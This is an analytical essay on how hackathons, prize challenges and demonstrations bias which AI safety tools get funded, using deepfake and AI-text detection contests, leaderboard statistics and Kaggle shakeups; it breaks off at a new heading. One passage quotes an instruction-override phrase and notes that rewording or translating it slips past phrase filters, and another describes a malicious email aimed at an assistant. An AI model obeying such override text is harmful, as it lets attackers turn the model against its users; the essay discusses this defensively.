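# How short competitive demonstrations bias which safety tools get built and funded

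## Contests, demonstrations and trials: what each can show

Governments, companies and universities often hold contests to find new safety tools, which are programs meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) and online media less harmful. Some detect deepfakes, which are pictures, video or sound made or altered by software to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Others detect AI-written text, or block prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The contests range from a weekend event at a university to a competition lasting several months with a million dollars in prizes. They attract people funders had not heard of, and they produce a winner on a known date.

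Critics argue that a brief event favours tools that look good while people are watching over tools that keep working afterwards, on new material and against people trying to defeat them. If builders then copy the winners and funders pay for them, the bias spreads from one event to a whole field. Whether this happens can be settled partly by reasoning but mostly by evidence.

### One detector, four events

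Suppose three students have an idea for a deepfake detector. It will take a picture of a face and return a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the picture is more likely to be fake.

They might take the idea to a hackathon, where teams spend a few days building something and then show it to judges. They start on Friday evening with some public code and have a few minutes to present on Sunday. The judges watch the detector mark a handful of faces and ask a question or two, but nobody has time to run it on ten thousand pictures.

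A prize challenge, a contest that pays for the best entry on a set problem, gives them longer, usually weeks or months. Meta and its partners created the best-known one for this kind of tool, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, in 2019. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) puts its prize money at 1 million US dollars, and that of a later contest from AI Singapore, the Trusted Media Challenge, at up to 500,000. Software scores the entries, and the organisers don't have to meet the students.

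A shared task is a research contest in which all teams work on the same problem, using the same data and scoring method. The reward is mainly a place in a published results table and a chance to describe the method. Shared tasks overlap with prize challenges, since many contests offer both money and a paper.

Finally, the students could take the detector to a showcase, where builders demonstrate working tools live to buyers, officials or the press, sometimes for an award. The students would probably choose the pictures themselves, or at least know what kind to expect.

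### From training data to a ranking

The hackathon and the showcase rely on people's impressions, while the other two rely on data. For example, *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent contest with four sets of face images, each split equally between real and fake.

Detectors first learned from a training set of 1,000 images labelled real or fake. The organisers made all the fakes in this set with one face-swapping program, then degraded the images with noise, blur, compression and colour changes. Teams could add any public dataset. They then tested their detectors on a validation set of 100 unlabelled images, uploading the scores to a website that compared them with the hidden answers and returned a mark. The students could make changes and upload again to see whether the mark improved.

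The public test set contained 1,000 new images, including fakes from software absent from the training set and rarer kinds of damage, such as salt-and-pepper specks. Teams received it 24 hours before the deadline and could submit once. Hopf and colleagues admit that a determined team could still have labelled the images by hand and trained on them. The leading teams therefore also handed over their code and trained models, which the organisers ran on a private test set that no team had seen. It held another 1,000 images, with one more method of forgery and two more kinds of damage. For those teams, the private result took precedence over the public one.

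In many prize challenges the public set is used for longer. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) describes a public set that ranked teams on a leaderboard throughout the contest and a private set that decided the final order. The private set combined more of the organisers' specially made footage with videos from other sources. Over months, a team can end up tuning its detector to the leaderboard, and the top public score is usually partly due to luck. Using a private set for the final ranking reduces both effects.

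To rank the teams, the organisers must reduce each detector's thousand answers to one number. The NTIRE contest used AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Suppose the students' detector gives two fakes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine pictures 0.6 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a fake with a genuine picture, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector would have an AUC of 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

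AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If those four scores were compressed into the range between 0.90 and 0.99, in the same order, the AUC would still be 0.75, but a newsroom that flags everything above 0.5 would flag every picture. Hopf and colleagues consider this independence from thresholds an advantage because it avoids penalising a detector whose scores drift on unfamiliar images. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the newsroom still has to pick a threshold, and the ranking does not show where to set it.

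The Deepfake Detection Challenge used log loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence. The penalty for each video is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the right answer, and the final score is the average penalty. Answering 50% every time gives a penalty of about 0.693 per video, while giving the right answer only a 1% chance gives a penalty of about 4.6. Two contests that use the same videos and differ only in how they score entries can therefore have different winners.

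After scoring, the organisers check the entries and award the prize. In the contest that *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports, the ten leading teams submitted their code, and the organisers checked it against the rules and chose the top three by AUC on the private set. By this stage the students' detector is reduced to a single score, which can reflect only what the organisers put into the test images.

Organisers know this and try to make the images harder. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* criticises how the two big prize challenges attempted this. Both applied common video processing to part of their test videos to imitate real conditions, but the paper argues that this does little to tell the detectors apart. It calls the ranking approach unreliable and proposes measuring several dimensions separately instead. The paper is promoting a rival method, which is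 a reason to treat its criticism with caution, but the criticism is specific enough to check against contest records.

### Demonstration, test and trial

Stark and Marres, in *Put to the Test*, define a test as an orchestrated attempt to reveal something's "potentially unknown properties or capacities". The word "unknown" matters because an event can be dramatic, public and technically demanding without revealing anything its organisers did not already know.

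The sociologist Harry Collins's 1988 paper, *Public experiments and displays of virtuosity*, distinguishes experiments, whose outcome is in doubt, from displays of virtuosity, in which performers stage a result they have already established. One of its cases is a train crash staged on 17 July 1984 by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB). As millions watched on television, the board drove a diesel train at 100 miles per hour into a flask, the heavy container in which it moved spent nuclear fuel by rail. The flask held. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) quotes the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that people who doubted this were "not going to be convinced by anything".

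The engineers had good reason to expect that outcome, because the crash came at the end of a four-year programme with more than a hundred tests of components, models and flasks. The CEGB's brochure for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), states that the aim was to "demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel. The National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* likewise describes the crash as a demonstration within a longer series of tests that included dropping and crushing. None of this suggests that the flasks were unsafe, and the crash did yield measurements. But most of the evidence for safety came from the earlier tests, which hardly anybody watched, and a viewer could not judge how this collision compared with an impact at a different angle or a long fire in a tunnel.

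*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) defines the "core-set" in Collins's subtitle as the scientists deeply involved in experiments or theory bearing directly on a controversy, often only a dozen or so. These people know what can go wrong. In a deepfake contest, the nearest equivalent is the handful of organisers and entrants who know which forgeries are in the test set and which are missing. A funder who reads the final table is in roughly the same position as the television viewer.

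An event's name doesn't reliably show what kind of event it is. In December 1984, two US agencies crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720 in the California desert, partly to try out a fuel additive meant to suppress fire. The crash ended in a fireball. The agencies called the event the Controlled Impact Demonstration, but by Collins's criterion it was an experiment, because nobody could be sure beforehand what would happen.

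Contests can also fall on either side of Collins's distinction. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe applies it to the robot driving races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2004. He calls them "genuine public experiments" because the agency set the course and any or all of the cars might fail on it in public. In their later demonstrations, companies controlled more tightly what could go wrong. One supplier, Delphi, told the US Senate about a drive from San Francisco to New York in which the car did 99 per cent of the driving, and others released videos of faultless city trips. In this history, the contests were more honest than the companies' demonstrations, which is a reason not to be suspicious of all contests.

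Demonstrators want control, and good ones get a lot of it. Lunenfeld (1998), who used to work computer graphics trade shows, recalled never feeling so in control of a digital system as in "demo-mode", running through a set series of routines. But control is rarely complete. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *TECH*, a collection on technology demonstrations, mention the supposedly bullet-proof glass that broke when Tesla presented its Cybertruck in 2019. They also describe the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol as a demonstration "wrapped as a competition". That seems only half right, because Lee could have won, even though the match was certainly staged for the world to watch.

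In a trial, people use a tool under working conditions for long enough for it to fail. For the students' detector, that might mean six months in a newsroom, checking whatever pictures readers send in. A trial can show how often the detector flags genuine photographs as fake, whether the staff start to ignore it, and whether forgers change their habits. Trials are slow, and they can also miss errors, since the newsroom may never find out which of the pictures the detector let through were fake.

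A pilot may be called a trial, but if nobody records its failures, it is closer to a long demonstration. *How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* (2025) examines street tests of automated vehicles and police pilots of facial recognition, and argues that such exercises dismantle the conditions for judging a technology from the standpoint of social life.

### Demoability and robustness

Demoability is how well a brief demonstration shows a tool's merits. People can engineer it separately from the tool. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) describe a demonstration they designed for their company's software. It was "primarily a marketing tool, not a product", and had its own visual design and story.

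Robustness is how well a tool keeps working on unfamiliar material and against people trying to defeat it. Hopf and colleagues call deepfake detection "nearly worthless in the real world" if slight damage to an image spoils it. This damage can be accidental, as when a website compresses a photograph, or added on purpose by a forger who has studied the detector.

The two qualities can go together. Consider a program that checks digital signatures on photographs. A camera signs each picture with a secret key, and the program confirms that nobody has altered the file since. On stage, the presenter changes a single pixel and the check fails at once. Away from the stage it works equally well on any subject, and a forger who lacks the key cannot practically produce a valid signature. (Its job is narrow: it gives no verdict on unsigned pictures, which are most pictures.)

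A chatbot phrase filter's only strength is that it is easy to demonstrate. In ten seconds, a presenter can type a well-known attack, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and the filter will block it and show a red banner. But anyone who rewords the order, or writes it in another language, may well get through.

A safeguard can be robust but hard to demonstrate. Suppose an AI assistant can read a user's email but has no permission to send any. However cleverly an attacker words a malicious message, the assistant cannot forward the user's files by email, because the surrounding software gives it no way to. That protection holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it makes a very poor demonstration, because the presenter can only point to something that did not happen, and a rival assistant that does send email will look more capable.

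### The argument in five steps

The charge against short events runs as follows.

1. A short event scores only what judges or software can observe within it.
2. Many important failures of safety tools appear outside it.
3. Ranking by event score therefore favours visible qualities over robustness, compared with some feasible alternative.
4. Builders and funders act on the rankings.
5. So the tools that people build and fund tilt towards demoability.

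"Bias" here means that one way of choosing favours some options more than another way would. It does not imply bad faith. A one-hour written exam favours people who write fast, even if every examiner would rather reward careful thought. A panel of honest judges can produce the same kind of bias by picking the best thing they saw.

The first premise seems obviously true, but it would be harmless if judges' scores predicted how tools performed a year later. They might, because what judges observe may be good evidence of what they cannot observe. For example, an engineer who reads the phrase filter's code can predict how it will fail without waiting for the failure.

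Records of how the tools perform in use would settle the second claim. It would be false if the tools failed about as often, and in the same ways, as they had in the contest.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is easy to test badly. The evidence must show that another entry, or another method of choosing, did better on later material at a cost someone would pay. Showing that a winning detector later broke down is not enough, because the losers might have broken down too, in which case the ranking did no harm. Other methods of choosing are feasible. In the contest that *DFGC 2022* describes, one group of entrants made forgeries and another built detectors, and the organisers added the forgeries to the detectors' test sets, enlarging the public one three times as new fakes arrived. The premise would fail if such designs picked the same winners as ordinary ones, or if the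 top entries in ordinary contests also proved the most robust.

The fourth premise is about how people respond to winners. Evidence against it would be that winners attract no more money, users or imitators than similar teams that placed lower. The comparison needs similar teams because strong teams tend both to win contests and to raise money, and they might have raised the money without winning.

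If contest rankings favour visible qualities only slightly, or funders give the rankings little weight, the bias in what people build could be too small to matter. Buyers might also correct it by running their own trials before they pay. The most direct evidence against such a bias would be a comparison showing that tools supported through contests are no less robust than tools supported through, say, ordinary grant review.

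## Choosing the top score: selection effects and Kaggle shakeups

Critics of short events claim that ranking by score favours visible qualities over robustness. Part of that claim follows from arithmetic, because the tool with the highest of many scores is usually both better and luckier than most of its rivals. Its robustness depends much more on how strongly score and robustness correlate among the entries than on the number of entries.

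### How robust is the winner?

Suppose *N* teams enter a deepfake contest. Each detector gets a score on the day and has some degree of robustness that nobody can observe yet, such as its accuracy a year later on the forgeries then in circulation. Both are expressed in standard deviations above or below the average entry, so a detector with a robustness of 1 is more robust than about 84% of the field. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that the relationship between them is a straight line with random scatter. The correlation *r* measures the strength and direction of that relationship. If *r* is 1, a detector's robustness can be predicted exactly from its score. If *r* is 0, the score is no help in predicting robustness, and if *r* is negative, high scorers tend to be less robust than the rest.

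A detector's robustness *R* then has one part that goes with its score *S* and one that doesn't:

*R* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

*Z* is the part of robustness unrelated to the score, and it averages zero across the field. The organisers pick the entry with the largest *S* regardless of its *Z*, so *Z* averages zero for winners too. The largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87 when *N* is 20 and 3.43 when *N* is 2,000. The winner's expected robustness is *r* times that average.

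| Correlation *r* | Winner of 20 entries | Winner of 2,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 3.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 2.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| −0.2 | −0.37 | −0.69 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a detector at the winner's expected level is more robust than about 71% of the field in the small contest and about 85% in the large one. So even a weak correlation makes the winner a better choice than a random entry. But in the large contest, the winner's expected robustness is only 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, while the most robust of the 2,000 detectors would be at about 3.43.

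Suppose the organisers of the small contest test more slowly and on fresher material, which raises the correlation to 0.6. Their winner then has an expected robustness of 1.12, slightly better than the winner of the contest a hundred times larger. The large contest would need roughly 6,000 entries to catch up, because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of entries. An organiser with spare money should therefore usually spend it on testing before publicity.

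The formula only places the winner relative to the field, so if every detector is fragile, a winner one standard deviation above average may still be useless. Entries are also rarely independent. Teams that start from the same public code tend to get similar results, so 2,000 entries may offer no more variety than a smaller number of independent ones. The correlation across the whole field can also make the contest look more reliable than it is, because a big contest attracts many half-finished entries that score badly and would also fail in use. These alone can produce a substantial *r*, while score and robustness may be barely related among the top fifty, where the winner comes from.

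### When the score competes with robustness

In the bottom row of the table, where *r* is −0.2, the winner is less robust than the average entry, and a larger contest widens the gap.

This can happen because teams have limited time. Suppose two equally skilled teams each have 40 working hours in a weekend. One spends 30 hours on the kind of face the judges will see and 10 on unfamiliar images, while the other spends 20 on each. The first team wins, though it spent half as long making its detector robust. If teams differed only in how they split their hours, the correlation between score and robustness would be −1. But teams also differ in skill. A third team that works twice as fast and splits its time evenly would beat the first on score and the second on robustness.

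To put this in symbols, let a team's score be *a* + *d* and its robustness *a* − *d*, where *a* reflects how much the team gets done and *d* how far it leans towards visible work. If *a* and *d* vary independently, then

*r* = (Var(*a*) − Var(*d*)) / (Var(*a*) + Var(*d*))

The correlation is negative whenever teams differ more in how they divide their effort than in how much they achieve. A correlation of −0.2 requires Var(*d*) to be 1.5 times Var(*a*). The model allows this ratio but gives no reason to assume it in any particular contest. When a contest mixes professionals with beginners, teams probably differ more in skill than in how they divide their effort.

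The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. When an employer wants several things done but can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable ones draw effort away from the rest. In a contest, this can do harm without making *r* negative. If a prize pulls every team towards visible work by the same amount, the ranking among them need not change, and the winner may well be the most robust detector entered, but all the detectors are less robust than they would have been without the prize. Comparing winners with losers would not reveal this, so one would have to compare the whole field with tools built under some other incentive.

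### The winner's curse

People often confuse this problem with the winner's curse, which is the tendency of the winner's score to be too high, however robust the winner is.

A detector's score on a limited number of images is partly luck. If its true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent images, its score will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For a detector that is right 90% of the time, the standard error on a test of 1,000 images is 0.0095, or just under one percentage point.

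If 20 detectors, all with a true accuracy of 90%, take such a test and their luck is independent, the best score will average about 91.8%. With 2,000 detectors it will average about 93.3%. The inflation is smaller when all of them face the same images, because they share some of the luck. On a fresh set of images from the same source, the winner would fall back to 90%. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the rule that, among equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high by the standard error times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. When the candidates differ in quality, this amount is multiplied by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If λ is one half, the winner of 20 is overrated by about 1.3 points instead of 1.8.

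Choosing the highest score also favours erratic entries over steady ones. In an auction where ten bidders estimate the value of the same item, a bidder whose estimate is exactly right wins only if all nine others guess too low. *Decision System Engineering* calculates that this happens about once in 500 auctions.

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in decisions generally and called it "the optimizer's curse". Overrating the winner is often harmless. With the 20 equal detectors, the organisers overrate their winner by 1.8 points but lose nothing by choosing it, since the others were just as good. A second test on fresh images of the same kind corrects the score. If *r* is negative, such retesting doesn't help, because the choice itself was poor and only a test of robustness would have changed it.

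The two problems overlap because luck in the score weakens its correlation with everything else, including robustness. If the quality that a contest tries to measure has a correlation of 0.5 with robustness, and 64% of the variation in scores reflects that quality, then the scores' correlation with robustness is only 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4. A larger test set can raise that correlation toward 0.5, but not above it.

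### Three causes of a shakeup

Contest records show some of this happening. On Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning contests, the change in teams' ranks between the public and the private test set is called the shakeup, and it can be very large. *Reflections on Kaggle competition*, by a competitor whose team climbed from near the bottom of the public table to near the top of the private one, lists overfitting to the public ranking first among the usual causes. Overfitting is one cause, but luck and differences between the data in the two test sets can produce similar changes in rank.

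Chance alone can change rankings. If the public and private sets each have 1,000 images, a detector with 90% accuracy will score about 1.3 points differently on the two, even if its builders never looked at the public ranking. When three hundred teams are within a point of one another, that difference can move a team a hundred places. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated this uncertainty for language model leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the test results. On one leaderboard, the top two models could each plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 models had overlapping ranges.

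Overfitting comes from tuning an entry to the public ranking. Each version a team tries is another chance to score well by luck, so its best public score tends to rise without a matching gain in quality. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this with a system whose developers report their best result on the same data they used to find it. The reported score was 1.5 points too high with three versions to choose from and 4.0 points too high with 50. According to the paper, comparisons of such scores partly measure how hard each team searched.

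The third cause is distribution shift, a systematic difference between the public and private data. The M5 contest, in which teams forecast Walmart's sales, had a public period followed by a private one. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores and fitted the pattern of earlier years, when sales had risen in June. Sales did not rise as expected in June 2016. Some teams in the public top hundred fell sharply, and some that had left their forecasts alone rose by a thousand places or more. The multiplier hurt teams only because the sales pattern changed, so this shakeup was caused by both tuning to the public scores and distribution shift.

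The pattern of score changes gives some clue to their cause. Luck moves individual teams up and down, with an average change near zero. Overfitting pulls down the teams that tried the most versions. A shift in the data usually moves nearly everyone in the same direction, including teams that submitted only once. A fall among the public leaders doesn't prove overfitting, because they reached the top partly through luck and would slip back on average even if each had submitted only one entry.

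### The record of 120 Kaggle contests

The best evidence on overfitting comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), which covers the 120 Kaggle classification contests that had at least 1,000 submissions and used a common scoring method. Kaggle normally divides the test data at random into a public and a private part, and teams submit answers for all of it without knowing which items are in which part. The difference between a submission's public and private scores therefore estimates how far its builders have fitted it to the public part.

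The most detailed analysis covered the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, starting with all the submissions. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled. Instead, private scores rose in step with public ones in 33 of the 34 contests. The four largest fitted this pattern, even though one of them had drawn 35,247 submissions.

Next they examined the top tenth of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst, and found some drop in scores on the private set. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the leaders' public scores were about one percentage point higher than their private ones. But in a speech-recognition contest, the leaders did about a point better on the private set.

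In their strictest check, they calculated how often a random division of the test data would produce a gap as large as the real one. Gaps too large to be due to chance appeared more often than expected, most of all among the top tenth and least among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But the check treats submissions as independent when many share code, and on a test set of nearly 200,000 items even a trivial gap is too large to be due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting may well have occurred, but that its effect was small, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

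The other 86 contests used AUC, log loss and similar scores. The researchers had only overall results for these, so they could not separate luck from overfitting as precisely, but the findings were broadly similar.

Five accuracy contests were exceptions, with much larger gaps between public and private scores. Three of those had tiny test sets, one with only 90 public items. Another used test data from the brain recordings of just seven people. The worst case was a contest to identify the floor surface under a robot from its motion sensors. Some of the floors sloped, so the robot's orientation revealed where it was, and the organisers had put separate stretches of recording into the public and private sets to limit this. Roelofs and colleagues list 19 outliers among the 120 contests. A few had small test sets, but in most the public and private sets differed in kind, appeared at different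 times, or were easy to tell apart. In a contest to predict malware infections, the private set contained extreme cases that the public one lacked. In a cancer contest, a team found the test answers on a public website.

This is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that months of competing against a leaderboard produce winners with meaningless scores. That mostly doesn't happen when test sets are large and split at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, which few short events come near. Their evidence comes from popular contests scored by software, so we can learn little from it about a weekend event where judges watch a detector mark ten faces.

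They also reasonably set the exceptions aside, because a difference between the two sets would have distorted their measurement of overfitting. For someone choosing a safety tool, those exceptions matter more than the other contests, because the final test differed from what teams had prepared for, as the conditions in which a safety tool is used usually do. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such shifts may be a more pressing problem than overfitting.

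### Why a random division hides failure on new material

Suppose the organisers of a deepfake contest collect 20,000 face images, in which all the fakes come from three programs, and split them at random into a public and a private half. Both halves will have nearly the same mix of fakes, so if a detector that has learned the traces of those programs scores 98% on the public half, it will score within a fraction of a point of that on the private half. It might do no better than guessing on fakes from a fourth program. The two scores will agree even if the organisers keep the private answers secret and allow only one entry per team. Their agreement is evidence only about how the detector will do on new images from the same pool.

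The same goes for accidental clues. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written by current and former Kaggle staff, describes several. In one contest, teams had to find artificial "alien" signals that the organisers had added to real radio-telescope recordings. The organisers matched the signals' averages and spread to the background, but their software computed the signals at a lower numerical precision than the recordings, and this tiny discrepancy was enough to tell the two apart. A detector that exploited it would have scored very well on any random share of that data but failed to detect real alien signals.

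*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) trained a separate detector for each of several language models, using 300 essays by the model and 100 by people, and tested each detector on further essays answering the same two questions. When the training and test essays came from the same model, distinguishing that model's essays from human writing was relatively easy. A contest that drew its training and test essays at random from one pool would always test this easy case.

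Organisers can avoid the problem by drawing the private set from a different source, as the Deepfake Detection Challenge partly did. This makes a shakeup likely, which contestants tend to resent, but a big shakeup of this kind may be a sign that the contest is working.

### A large shakeup in a contest for AI-text detectors

In the Kaggle contest "LLM - Detect AI Generated Text", which closed on 22 January 2024, teams had to distinguish student essays from essays written by language models. It attracted 4,300 teams and more than 110,000 submissions, according to *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova et al., 2024).

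Scores fell sharply when the private results came out. CLIST's *LLM - Detect AI Generated Text* (2024), a set of standings on a contest-tracking site, lists the changes for fourteen teams. All fourteen scores fell, by between 0.006 and 0.174 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a median fall of about 0.07. The team that lost only 0.006 climbed 1,023 places to finish eighth. These teams are not a random sample of the 4,300, so their results don't show how large the shakeup was across the whole field.

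Luck is a poor explanation for the drops, because the test data contained more than 9,000 essays, enough to keep chance differences well below 0.07, and luck should have raised some of the fourteen scores. Overfitting to the public ranking probably contributed, but the team whose score fell most, by 0.174, made its last submission on 1 November 2023, almost twelve weeks before the close, and must have had little opportunity to tune anything. The main cause was most likely some difference that made the private essays harder than the public ones.

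The team in 121st place published enough detail to show what the public ranking had missed. Lizhecheng02, in *Kaggle-LLM-Detect_AI_Generated_Text*, reports that its chosen entry, a weighted mix of several simple classifiers, scored 0.970 on the public set and 0.907 on the private one. After the deadline the team scored another mix, with more weight on a classifier that had looked mediocre in public. It also got 0.970 on the public set, but 0.928 on the private one. On the public set, then, the two mixes were level, while on harder material one was clearly better. (The second figure is probably a little flattering, because the team singled out that mix after it could see private scores. That is the winner's curse again.)

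The private ranking seems to have partly rewarded breadth. The winners fine-tuned a wide range of language models on real student essays so that the models would write more like students, then trained their detectors on the resulting essays (a copy of their code is in *llm-detect-ai*). Someone building a detector for schools might well do the same. The sixth-placed team trained its final classifier on human essays alone, which made it less dependent on any particular language model.

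Other successful tactics would not help outside the contest. Chamezopoulos and colleagues point out that many competitors focused on working out which prompts the organisers had used to generate the test essays, which may limit how far the findings carry over to real use. Some teams also trained on the test essays themselves. They took the essays their detector had classified with the most confidence, treated those classifications as correct, and retrained the detector on them. The team in 21st place did this several times and improved its scores on both sets. A teacher checking one suspicious essay could not do the same, because they would not have 9,000 others from the same source to train on.

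So the contest supports both sides. The public ranking poorly predicted even the contest's own final results, and a funder who had chosen from it would have passed over the team that came eighth. The private test set corrected much of that, but it still rewarded knowledge of how the organisers had built the test. There is no reason to expect that part of a team's score to correlate with robustness.

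### Measuring a field or choosing a tool

In 2019 the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner criticized contests of this sort in a widely shared essay, *AI competitions don't produce useful models*. He was responding to a new contest for software that finds bleeding in brain scans. He calls a model useful if it works for the task it was trained on. He accepts that a contest may lead to a good general design, but doubts that the winning program itself is any good.

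His argument starts with coin tosses. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, the chance of eight or more heads is about 5%. If a hundred people do it, the chance that at least one of them gets eight or more is over 99%, and that person will sincerely believe the coin is special. Limiting each team to one entry keeps a team from being misled by the luckiest of its own attempts, but the winner is still picked from many teams, so the top score may still be due to luck. Even a better entry has trouble standing out. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gets eight or more heads in only 17% of attempts, while at least one of the 99 people with fair coins will almost certainly do so.

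Oakden-Rayner then applied this to real leaderboards. One contest, to outline collapsed lungs on X-rays, had 3,200 cases, and its top two entries differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oakden-Rayner estimated that confirming a difference that small would take 920,000 cases, or 2.6 million after adjusting for the roughly 500 entries. The winner received $30,000 and the runner-up received nothing. By Oakden-Rayner's estimate, the winner was clearly better only than entries ranked 192nd or lower. In a pneumonia contest with 3,000 test images and 350 teams, the cutoff was 30th place.

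He has since said that the statistics are wrong, though meant to be "wrong in the right direction". They do overstate the uncertainty in the scores. His calculation appears to treat each entry as if it were tested on different patients, when all were tested on the same ones. Suppose two detectors are each right 90% of the time and disagree on only 2% of 1,000 shared images. The standard error of the difference between them is then about 0.45 points, against 1.3 if they had been tested on separate images. His correction for multiple entries is also cautious. More realistic figures would shrink the group of indistinguishable leaders, though a gap of 0.0014 would probably still be within the noise.

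A larger problem is that Oakden-Rayner's conclusion goes further than his argument supports. If the top 30 entries in the pneumonia contest really are indistinguishable, the contest still separated 30 good entries from 320 worse ones, and choosing the winner over another of the 30 makes almost no difference. Whether any of the 30 is useful depends on how well it performs on patients, which comparing them with each other can't show. His essay gives less space to an argument that does address usefulness. A test set may happen to contain mostly one type of bleeding, and a program that is very good at that type and poor at the others will win. This problem comes from what the test set contains, and more entrants would make it worse.

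He also suspected that years of progress on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, were largely "crowdsourced overfitting", but the evidence goes against this. Sculley and colleagues report that when researchers built a new ImageNet test set from scratch, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original.

Sculley and colleagues take almost the opposite view and want the field to treat contests as "the gold standard for empirical rigor" in evaluating generative AI. Their main worry is leakage, which is any way a system gets information it shouldn't have, such as test questions in its training data. They propose treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Contests work well under this strict rule because thousands of teams can attempt new problems at the same time, before the problems spread. Some contests go further and test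 on material that did not exist when entries closed. The Konwinski Prize, for programs that fix software faults, froze its entries for three months and then tested them on faults reported during that time.

The authors all work or worked at Kaggle, which Google owns, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They are still frank about failures, writing that every contest has more ways to go wrong than to go right. But they overstate the evidence when they cite Roelofs and colleagues as showing that public rankings are a remarkably good guide to the order of teams on private data. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and, apart from an informal check, deliberately left out rank changes, because teams with nearly equal scores can change places even when nothing is wrong.

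Sculley and colleagues give one good example of contest winners working in practice. In a contest to predict how fast the RNA in vaccines breaks down, teams improved on the best existing method by 25% in four weeks, and the hosts then confirmed that the solutions also worked on much longer molecules than any in the contest. Sculley and colleagues otherwise list the connection between contests and real-world performance as a subject for future research.

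Oakden-Rayner and Sculley's team agree about more than their papers' titles suggest, because they want different things from a contest. Sculley and his colleagues want to know what current methods can do, so it hardly matters to them who wins. If 300 teams attempt the same 3,000 images and the best 30 all score near 94%, then current methods achieve about 94% on images like those, and the estimate would be much the same without the winner. Luck largely averages out across teams, and so does an occasional leak that only one team exploits. Oakden-Rayner is thinking of a hospital that has to install one program and use it on its own patients.

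A newsroom choosing a deepfake detector is in the same position as the hospital. It could reasonably treat the top 30 as a shortlist, and almost any of them will do if readers send in pictures much like those in the contest. If the pictures are different, the order of the 30 is little help, and the detector that would work best for the newsroom may not be on the shortlist at all. It may have finished 200th.

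## Material the contest did not contain: the record of deepfake detection

Deepfake contests show how detectors perform when the final test includes material the teams did not prepare for. The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–20 is the most informative case, because half of its private test set came from the internet and the organisers published the winners' scores on each half.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

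Meta, then called Facebook, announced the contest in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition) and researchers from eight universities. The million-dollar contest ran on Kaggle from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020, and 2,114 teams submitted 35,109 detectors.

The organisers made most of the material themselves. They paid 3,426 people to talk on camera in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, without professional lighting or make-up, and used several programs to swap faces among some of them. Teams received 119,154 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake.

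The public test set had 4,000 clips, half of them fake, showing 214 people who did not appear in the training clips. The private set had 10,000 clips. Half were more of the organisers' own footage, with another 260 people and new distortions, such as the dog masks and flower crowns that social media apps put on faces. The other half came from the internet and included both deepfakes and harmless videos. The organisers added makeup tutorials and paintings as hard cases, and put the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on genuine videos to catch detectors that had learned to react to YouTube material.

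Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports a best accuracy of 82.56% on the public set. The winning detector, by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% on the private set. These figures belong to different detectors, though retellings often present them as a 17-point fall by one. Seferbekov's detector had ranked fourth on the public set, and the next four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. All five came from the top 2% of the public table, so it worked well as a shortlist, but it poorly predicted the final order of the teams on it.

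Neither percentage seems to be the share of clips a detector got right, which is what accuracy usually means. The contest ranked entries by log loss, and the winning log loss of 0.42798 converts exactly into Meta's figure: *e*^(−0.42798) = 0.6518. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities the detector gave to the right answers. Meta does not explain the calculation, but a match to four digits is unlikely to be chance. The winner probably got a higher share of clips right. Its log loss on the contest-made half was 0.198, which usually corresponds to about 90% accuracy. If it had been right on only 65% of all clips, it would have been right on about 40% of the internet ones, which is worse than random guessing.

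By the same conversion, the public leader's log loss was about 0.19, and this can be compared with the winners' private results.

### Contest-made clips and internet clips
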